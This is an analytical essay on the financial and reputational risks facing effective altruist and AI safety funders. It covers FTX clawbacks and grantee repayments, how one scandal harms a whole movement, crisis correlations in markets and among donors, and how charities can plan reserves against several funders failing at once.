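Having many independent bets does not help either, because one founder's profits can make up for another's losses, but the honesty of other founders does not undo one founder's fraud. Suppose 1,000 members each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a scandal that costs the pool $20 million. The average cost is $20 million a year, and there is a 63% chance of at least one scandal each year.

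Success can benefit other members too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Y Combinator, a programme for startups, which found it easier to attract investors and founders once Airbnb and Dropbox were widely known. If winning the 60% bet brought other members $2 million in new support, the bet would be worth taking as long as losing it cost them less than $8 million.

### How a bankrupt firm's estate recovers donations

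When an American company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can for the people the company owed. The estate can also sue to recover money the company paid out before it failed, which is usually called a clawback. FTX's *Complaint for Avoidance and Recovery of Transfers* (2023), filed against a group of people and companies, relies on several clawback rules. The main ones cover different periods before FTX's bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022.

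| Rule | Usual reach | FTX payments covered | What the estate must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days, or one year for insiders | From 13 August 2022 | The company was insolvent and paid one creditor's existing debt ahead of the others |
| Fraudulent transfer, federal law | 2 years | From 11 November 2020 | The company meant to cheat its creditors, or it was in financial trouble and received too little in return |
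| Fraudulent transfer, Delaware law | 4 years | From 11 November 2018 | Much the same |

A transfer can be fraudulent even if the recipient is innocent. Someone who sold office furniture to FTX at a fair price and in good faith could keep the money, because FTX received something of equal value. But a charity usually gives its donors nothing in return, so good faith alone does not protect it.

Under American law, if an individual goes bankrupt, the estate generally cannot recover donations of up to 15% of that person's gross income for the year, unless they were made to cheat creditors. This protection does not cover gifts from companies.

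People who received the money through a charity have a better defence than those who received it directly from the bankrupt company. If a charity used an FTX grant to pay a researcher $80,000 for a year's work, she can keep her salary as long as she earned it and did not know that anything was wrong. A student who received a prize or a scholarship would have a harder case, but the estate might not sue. In a forum discussion started by Habryka, one commenter pointed out that FTX's court filing described lawsuits against many smaller recipients of this kind as uneconomical.

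The estate had two years to sue. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, that deadline passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have asked for more time. Recipients should therefore be safe from a suit unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding the money did not extend it.

### What FTX's grantees paid back

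The largest known repayment by an effective altruist group came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that then housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. According to its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

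The American charity paid most of the money. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron 2023) reported that FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge in November 2023 to approve that charity's settlement. The estate in effect gave up its claim to about $2.7 million more in payments from 2018 and 2019. The commenter in the discussion started by Habryka thought the charity had a much better defence for the 2018 payments, because they were more than four years old and Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to *Charity Inquiry*, a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales.

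Effective Ventures assured donors that new donations would not go towards the settlement. All the settlement money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. That protected the individual projects' budgets, but the pool still lost whatever those donors would otherwise have funded.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, decided within weeks of FTX's collapse to return its $1.25 million grant. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters who could replace the money. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants on projects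 they would not otherwise have started.

BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that FTX was demanding $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and a conference venue in Berkeley. FTX claimed that its money had helped to buy the venue, a former hotel. Lightcone put its FTX grants at about $4 million and said it had spent almost all of that on other programmes before the collapse. The estate refused Lightcone's offer of a large part of its remaining cash and assets. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reported that the estate also wanted to examine payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

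The repayments by Effective Ventures and ARC come to about $28 million. That is 0.14% of the roughly $20 billion that effective altruist donors still had in November 2022, and far less than the $16.5 billion that FTX's founders had been expected to give. But a clawback can ruin a single organisation. If a charity has spent $800,000 of a $1 million grant and must return the full amount, it has to find $800,000 elsewhere, possibly while other former grantees of the same donor are also looking for money.

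The collapse also took up a lot of staff time. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures then decided to turn all its projects into separate legal organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. Each project now has to pay for its own administration, but a lawsuit against one no longer threatens the others.

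A charity can limit its exposure by asking who is legally making a gift and whether that person or company owes money to customers or lenders. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a donor's company will go bankrupt within four years and its estate will recover the whole gift. A $1 million grant is still worth about $950,000 on average, before legal costs, so the charity has little reason to refuse it. But the charity should be able to survive repaying the money.

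### Why one scandal can harm a whole movement

In 2017, five years before FTX failed, 80,000 Hours warned that the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a major setback was "to get caught up in a major negative scandal" that permanently damaged its reputation. 80,000 Hours described reputation as part of what lets a community's members work with outsiders. In its rough formula, what a community can achieve equals the sum of its members' skills, connections and credentials, multiplied by their ability to coordinate, so damage to that ability makes every member less effective.

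80,000 Hours thought that the size of a community usually makes little difference to the total harm one member's bad behaviour does to the others. In a group of 1,000, it affects ten times as many colleagues as in a group of 100, but the member is a tenth as large a share of the group, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The exception is a story that spreads widely, such as a murder, which people would remember whether the group had 100 members or 10,000, just as they fear plane crashes far more than the statistics justify.

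This makes scandals a bigger problem as a movement grows. Suppose each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a scandal, and each scandal makes every member 1% less effective for a year. A group of 100 should expect to lose 0.01 years of one member's work annually. A group of 1,000 should expect ten times as many scandals, each hurting ten times as many people, for an annual loss of one full year of one member's work, a hundred times as much.

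80,000 Hours advised members to take fewer risks with the community's reputation, phrase their messages more carefully, and be unusually honest and considerate. The organization still presented Bankman-Fried as a role model until FTX failed.

### How much FTX damaged the movement's reputation

The damage was easiest to see among effective altruists. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group that regularly surveys them, asked how the collapse had affected their views. Their average satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale but remained positive. Most still trusted the movement's organisations, but more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders and public figures.

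Effective altruism had little reputation to lose among the general public. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities had surveyed about 6,000 American adults and estimated that no more than about 3% knew what it was. A scandal may still be the first thing many people hear about the movement. But the movement depends more on a few thousand officials, journalists, donors and possible recruits, whose opinions would barely show up in a national survey.

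Some journalists still use FTX against people who had no part in it. Shultz (2026) did so in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. He called Bankman-Fried the most infamous effective altruist, said he "made the whole enterprise look like a sham", and used this to criticise Anthropic's founders and its newly rich staff. He also thought two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were being disingenuous when they played down their links to the movement. This is one writer's opinion, but it suggests that distancing oneself from a discredited ally can look dishonest.

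Critics can also use a member's personal opinions against her colleagues. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is one of the outside evaluators that AI companies rely on. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) tried to discredit it partly by citing its chief executive's past support for open borders. The same article criticised another AI safety researcher for once calling for special restrictions on Donald Trump's speech. It used both cases to portray AI safety experts as a partisan class seeking control over technology, although neither immigration nor social media has much to do with testing AI models.

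A month later, Wang (2026) accused effective altruists in Silicon Valley of a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. The article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in the student newspaper The Stanford Review and described political committees, charities, research groups and advocates as parts of one network. Advocates for any cause coordinate, and that is not a scandal. But when critics treat separate groups as one campaign, a mistake by any of them becomes a reason to distrust them all.

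Funders have begun to react to this kind of risk. On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its recommendations for the year's main grant round. According to Manifund, it withdrew one three days later because it had learned of public statements by the recipient that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its donors would not pay the rest of the grant, though the recipient had already received an earlier, faster grant.

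These attacks have not stopped AI safety advocates from gaining political influence. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the committee had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Any damage FTX did to the advocates' reputation did not prevent these gains, though it may have limited them.

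One person's conduct can also help the whole movement. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days. AI company chief executives added to the surge by calling for a slowdown, so his resignation was not the only cause. Resigning as he did was a risk, and an overcautious movement might have advised him to leave quietly.

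### Whether fear of scandal makes a movement timid

A movement that tries to avoid every possible scandal will give up a lot of good work. Suppose funders are considering 100 projects, each with an expected benefit of $2 million and a 1% chance of a scandal that would cost other members $50 million. The scandal risk reduces the value of each project by $500,000. Rejecting all 100 would avoid an expected $50 million of harm but forgo $200 million in expected benefits. Rejection makes sense only if a scandal would cost more than $200 million. Funders should estimate the likely harm and weigh it against the benefits.

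These estimates are easy to get wrong, and foundation staff have a personal reason to exaggerate the harm, because journalists may blame them for a grant that causes a scandal but nobody will blame them for rejecting a good project. A foundation can partly correct for this by asking staff to record the expected benefits of the controversial proposals they reject.

Vague rules make the problem worse. Manifund reports that the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". An applicant may be unsure whether this covers a blunt attack on an AI company, and she may tone down accurate criticism to protect her grant. A fund could reduce this effect by publishing examples of what it will not support and checking applicants' public statements before announcing their grants.

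Fear of scandal can also lead people to hide problems, which usually makes the eventual scandal worse. Suppose an organisation discovers misconduct that would cost the movement $5 million if the organisation disclosed it now, but $50 million if somebody else exposed it later. Hiding it has a lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, six people are enough to raise the chance above 10%. The misconduct may also continue while it is hidden.

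80,000 Hours says members should actively point out important negative information when the stakes are high. It says they should be most willing to share concerns about people in powerful positions, for example by warning those about to appoint a leader with a record of serious dishonesty. It also advises them to check the facts before publishing a concern, to avoid starting false rumours.

Lawsuits make openness harder. Effective Ventures did not publish the details of its FTX investigation because doing so could reveal what people had said in confidence and weaken its legal protections. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the charities' leaders had ignored warning signs. *Organizations that return FTX funds* offered legal tips anonymously because its writer, whose organisation had heard from the estate's lawyers, did not want to annoy them.

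Punishing people who speak to outsiders could do more harm than the embarrassment it prevents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and that they warned the dismissals could discourage its staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts. OpenAI denied dismissing them for speaking out. The same danger exists in a movement where a few funders pay most of the salaries, because a researcher who discovers that a major donor is dishonest may lose her income by saying so.

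Members can take large risks without harming other members if they fail. A founder can use her own money and that of investors who understand the odds, keep customers' deposits in separate accounts, and let outside auditors check them. She can also wait until she has sold some shares before promising donations, so that charities do not hire staff expecting money she may never have. If her company then fails, she and her investors lose their stakes, but other members have nothing to repay or explain.

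## Why correlations rise in a crisis

A field with ten equal funders can look well diversified for years and then lose most of that protection in one bad year. Suppose each funder's giving has a volatility of 30% and the correlation between any two funders is ρ. The variance of the total is then

0.3² × (1/10 + 9/10 × ρ).

If ρ rises from 0.1 in calm years to 0.8 in a crisis, the total's volatility rises from about 13% to about 27%, almost as high as a single funder's. The last column of the table assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero.

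| Correlation between any two funders | Volatility of the total | Equivalent number of independent funders | Chance that the total falls by 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 10 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 5.3 | 1 in 90 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.8 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 1.2 | 1 in 7 |

A grantee who looks only at recent years can easily miss how correlations rise in a crisis. If one year in ten is a crisis, five years of data have a 59% chance of containing no crisis.

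### Whether markets become more closely linked

Correlations between stock markets rise in turbulent periods, but part of the rise is a statistical effect. Suppose British shares move half as much as American shares, plus independent movements of their own with a volatility of 10%. If American shares also have a volatility of 10%, the correlation between the two markets is 0.45. If American volatility triples to 30%, the correlation rises to 0.83. British shares respond no more strongly to American ones than before, but the American influence is now larger relative to Britain's own movements.

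Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, derived a correction for this effect. If the first market's variance rises by a factor of 1 + δ in a crisis, and the measured correlation is r, the correlation at normal volatility is

r / √(1 + δ × (1 − r²)).

In the British example, variance rises ninefold, so δ is 8 and the formula turns 0.83 back into 0.45.

The two economists then re-examined three crises. They counted a case of contagion when another country's correlation with the market where the crisis began was significantly higher during the crisis than over the whole period.

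| Crisis | Other markets tested | Contagion before the correction | Contagion after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Mexican devaluation, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Hong Kong crash, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 |

Belgium's measured correlation with Hong Kong, for instance, rose from 0.14 before the 1997 crash to 0.71 in the month after it, but the corrected figure for that month was only 0.37. Forbes and Rigobon concluded that these markets had been closely linked all along.

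Forbes and Rigobon's tests could easily have missed a moderate change, because the Hong Kong crisis period lasted one month and the Mexican one less than two weeks. Even after the correction, the average correlation with Hong Kong was 0.32 during the crisis, compared with 0.22 before it. The correction also assumes that shocks travel in only one direction and that no hidden event hits both markets. Based on early results, Forbes and Rigobon thought these assumptions made little difference. But Rigobon (2016), in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, warned that when volatility changes, two-way shocks and hidden common events bias such tests by amounts that vary over time.

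In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) avoided the volatility problem by separating large falls from large rises. They compared monthly returns in the United States with those in Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. If returns followed a bell curve with a constant correlation, the correlation among extreme movements in the same direction would shrink towards zero as the movements became larger. The table shows their results for the United States and Britain.

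| Monthly movement, measured from the average | Prediction with constant correlation | Actual correlation, falls | Actual correlation, rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Over 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Over 5 points | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Over 8 points | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Over 10 points | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Only the large rises fitted the prediction. Across the four pairs of countries, the correlation averaged 0.505 for large falls and 0.124 for large rises, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. The crash of October 1987 cannot explain the difference by itself, since the British market had 29 months with losses of more than 8%. High volatility alone cannot explain it either, because it would have affected rises as well as falls.

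The two pairs of economists tested different things, so both can be right. Forbes and Rigobon asked whether a crisis in one country changed that country's links with others. Longin and Solnik asked whether big losses occur together across countries more often than a standard model predicts. Big losses would do this if negative worldwide shocks were larger than positive ones, even if the links between countries never changed.

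For people who depend on a pool of donors, the losses are the same whichever explanation is correct. If the 30% volatility of each of the ten funders combines a common part of 9.5% with a separate part of 28.5%, the correlation between funders is 0.1. If only the common part changes, and it triples, the correlation rises to 0.5 and the total's volatility rises from 13% to 30%. The grantees then face more than twice as much risk because the common events are larger, even though each funder is no more sensitive to them. The total's volatility is higher than the 22% in the first table because each funder has also become more volatile.

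### How one firm's trouble reaches others

Firms that own the same assets can harm one another without doing business together. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares lost heavily, although American shares as a whole rose on the first two of those days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo inferred that at least one large investor had needed cash and sold its holdings quickly. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar models. Many of them had invested borrowed money, so their losses led them to sell as well. Much of the loss reversed on 10 August, which suggests the shares' long-term prospects had hardly changed.

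A firm can also fail because its lenders become afraid to lend. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary depositors and borrowed most of the rest on financial markets. In August 2007, investors who were worried about American mortgages stopped lending to many banks. Northern Rock had very little money in risky American mortgages, but it could not renew its borrowing and asked the Bank of England for help in September. Depositors then queued to take out their savings.

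Bad news about one firm can make people doubt others like it. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, an American fund that savers treated almost like a bank account, lost money on the debt of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just failed. Lehman's debt was only about 1% of the fund's assets. Within about a week, investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds, including some that owned no Lehman debt. Investors could not easily tell which funds were safe, and withdrawing their money cost them almost nothing.

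Forbes and Rigobon also describe a political theory. When one government stops defending its currency, others face less criticism for doing the same, so devaluations cluster. Funders may behave similarly, since a foundation attracts less blame for cutting its grants when everyone else is cutting theirs.

### When every bank diversifies in the same way

Each bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money, but if all of them choose the same mix of assets, they will fail together. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but makes a system-wide crisis more likely.

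Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan. Each kind independently has a 90% chance of no loss, an 8% chance of losing 20% and a 2% chance of losing 60%. A bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its assets.

| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of loan each | 10% | 1% |
| Half of each kind | 4.6% | 4.6% |

With mixed holdings, a 20% loss on one kind of loan costs each bank only 10%, and both survive, but a 60% loss costs each bank 30%, and both fail. Mixing cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half but makes a double failure almost five times as likely. Mixing is worse if a double failure does more than five times as much harm as a single one. Wagner found that when joint failures do extra harm, the best amount of diversification can be very small.

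The result depends on rare, very large losses. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) modelled networks of connected institutions and found that diversification became harmful once about 2% of shocks came from a distribution with extreme outcomes. Beale and colleagues (2011) studied systems with more banks and more assets. They found that a regulator who fears many failures at once should want each bank to diversify, but differently from the others.

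The same table could describe two research groups with two funders. Each group is safer if it gets half of its budget from each funder, but a severe cut by either funder can then close both groups. If only one group closes, the other can hire some of its researchers and continue part of its work. If both close, the researchers may leave the field.

### Grantees in late 2022

Several sources of AI safety funding stopped or paused within weeks of FTX's failure. The FTX Future Fund stopped paying. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism community building because it had less money and expected more applicants, and it needed to decide how much to raise its standard for grants. A group that had lost an FTX grant therefore could not count on Open Philanthropy to replace it.

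The pause was partial. Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises, paid to prevent serious disruption at its core grantees, and made some urgent grants. It lifted the pause around the end of December.

Smaller funders slowed down too, and delay alone can cause a shortage, as with Northern Rock's lenders. A forum thread from December, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* (2022), describes how High Impact Engineers won approval for a grant in September, then learned in mid-November that Effective Ventures, the fund's parent charity, had paused payments. The group signed a grant agreement some weeks later but was still waiting for the money. Another reader had applied for a job with a city group and was told that hiring was on hold because of funding. The head of EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, replied that it was still paying grants and assessing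 applications, but more slowly than usual.

The thread also shows how doubt about one organisation can spread to another. One commenter pointed out that Effective Ventures might have to repay its FTX donations and had published no reassurance about its finances. He stressed that this was a worst case, but he decided not to give through Effective Ventures that year because he could easily send the money elsewhere or wait. The investors who fled money-market funds in 2008 reasoned in much the same way. Effective Ventures later settled with FTX's estate without using new donations.

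People who needed emergency money turned to the same few donors. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had never received all the money the Future Fund had promised, and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's customers. The head of EA Funds sent applicants affected by FTX to this programme. According to EA Funds (2023), Open Philanthropy had recently provided all of EA Funds' operating budget and a substantial share of the budgets of two of its funds. An applicant who approached both organisations was therefore relying largely on the same source of money.

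EA Funds was also too small to replace the Future Fund. Its *June 2023* (2023) reports that in 2022 the Infrastructure Fund received 595 applications for a total of $77.8 million and recommended about $11.3 million in grants. Nobody has published a total for the emergency help that grantees received. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, but records its support for organisations separately.

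The shortage continued into the next year. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports a fund manager's warning in September that the Infrastructure Fund was short of $550,000 a month for the next six months, and the Long-Term Future Fund, also part of EA Funds, of $450,000 a month. One cause was that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy were becoming more independent of each other, although this should make funding safer in the long run.

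### How charities differ from banks

A bank that loses half of its assets is bankrupt, because it still owes its depositors and lenders the full amount. A foundation that loses half of its assets usually owes very little and can keep giving. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion gives away $500 million a year and then loses half of its money. If its investments return 5% a year after inflation, it can keep giving $500 million a year for about 14 years.

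Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its grants in 2022 despite its losses, and it expected to give over $700 million in 2023. Despite the higher bar for grants, it expected its budget for AI safety and related causes to stay flat or grow, because so many good projects had lost their other funding. It chose to spend at about half the rate that would use up its money for these causes within 20 years.

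Some readers of Open Philanthropy's first announcement wanted it to go further. One argued that the researchers, project ideas and people who could assess them were still there, so each extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. Others replied that FTX had funded some weak projects, and suggested three-month grants to help the staff of those projects move on. Both views are compatible with spending more in a bad year, but they differ on how many of the projects FTX funded deserved rescue.

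Donors can also respond to an appeal, which a bank's creditors rarely do. According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy offered to match up to $3.5 million in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, and other donors had used the full offer by 21 December 2023.

Charities are worse off than banks in one respect, because no institution has a duty to rescue a research group. Northern Rock could borrow from the Bank of England, and the American government guaranteed money-market funds within days of the run in 2008. Charities also have commitments that resemble debts, such as leases and salaries, and a researcher who leaves because her contract has run out may not come back when funding recovers.

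### Preparing for several funders to fail at once

A charity's simplest protection is a reserve, but money held in reserve isn't funding research. Suppose a dollar does 10% less good if the charity spends it a year later than planned, and there is a 10% chance of a funding crisis in the meantime. Saving the dollar is worthwhile if it would do more than 1.9 times as much good in the crisis as it would now. Paying a good team for three months until a new grant arrives could easily meet that standard, but keeping a weak project open probably would not.

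Charities can share a reserve only if they are unlikely to need it at the same time. Suppose ten charities with budgets of $2 million each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in a year. If their losses are independent, a shared reserve of $3 million is enough in almost 99% of years, while separate reserves would tie up $10 million. But if all ten depend on the same donor, they will each need $1 million in the same year, and the shared reserve will cover only 30% of the loss.

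A grantmaking fund's reserves can also run out quickly. By March 2024, the Infrastructure Fund had $2.3 million in reserve (Zhang, 2024, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*). At the rate it recommended grants in 2022, this would have lasted about two and a half months.

Funders can help by promising money for several years. In November 2022 a grantee with two years left on an Open Philanthropy grant was much safer than one whose grant was about to end. But these promises leave less money for new projects in a bad year. If a foundation has already promised $200 million of a $300 million budget, a 30% cut leaves only $10 million for new grants, however good the applicants are. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to make borderline grants after FTX collapsed, partly because grantees might come to count on money that it would later want for better projects. Multi-year promises also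 depend on the donor's reliability, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered.

A foundation can keep its grant commitments more easily if it holds the money for them in safe assets. If it gives $500 million a year and keeps two years of grants in short-term government debt, it does not have to sell shares after a crash. If shares return three percentage points more on average, this reserve costs $30 million a year, or 6% of its grants. The reserve is worth more to a foundation whose wealth is mostly in AI companies, because a fall in their shares could reduce other donors' budgets at the same time.

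Charities and funders should also test their plans against losing several funders at once. Many organisations ask only what would happen if their largest funder left. Suppose a charity spends $200,000 a month and has $600,000 in reserve. Each year it receives $1.2 million from a foundation, $400,000 from a fund that depends on the same donor as the foundation, $400,000 from an investor in technology companies, and $400,000 from a government. The table shows how long the reserve would last if the charity did not cut its spending and got no emergency help.

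| What happens | Income lost per year | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The investor stops giving | $400,000 | 18 months |
| The foundation stops giving | $1.2 million | 6 months |
| The foundation and the related fund stop giving | $1.6 million | 4.5 months |
| All three private donors halve their giving | $1 million | 7 months |
| All three private donors stop giving | $2 million | 3.6 months |

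The charity has four sources of income, but two thirds of its money comes from one fortune. It could respond by saving more, looking for a donor in another industry, or deciding in advance which project to close first. It should not necessarily save enough to survive the scenario in the last row, because if every AI safety group held six months of spending, and the field spent all of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026, about $900 million would sit unused.

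Large funders can run the same test on their grantees and decide beforehand whom to protect. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the relevant grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out which it would still have made with less money. If it had already had an up-to-date ranking, it might not have needed to pause for so long. Maintaining one takes time from scarce grantmakers, and a leaked list could embarrass the groups near the bottom. Several grantees nonetheless said they would be happy to see their own rankings published. Others thought Open Philanthropy should at least tell each grantee its ranking privately, so that those most likely to lose their funding could look for other donors before a crisis.
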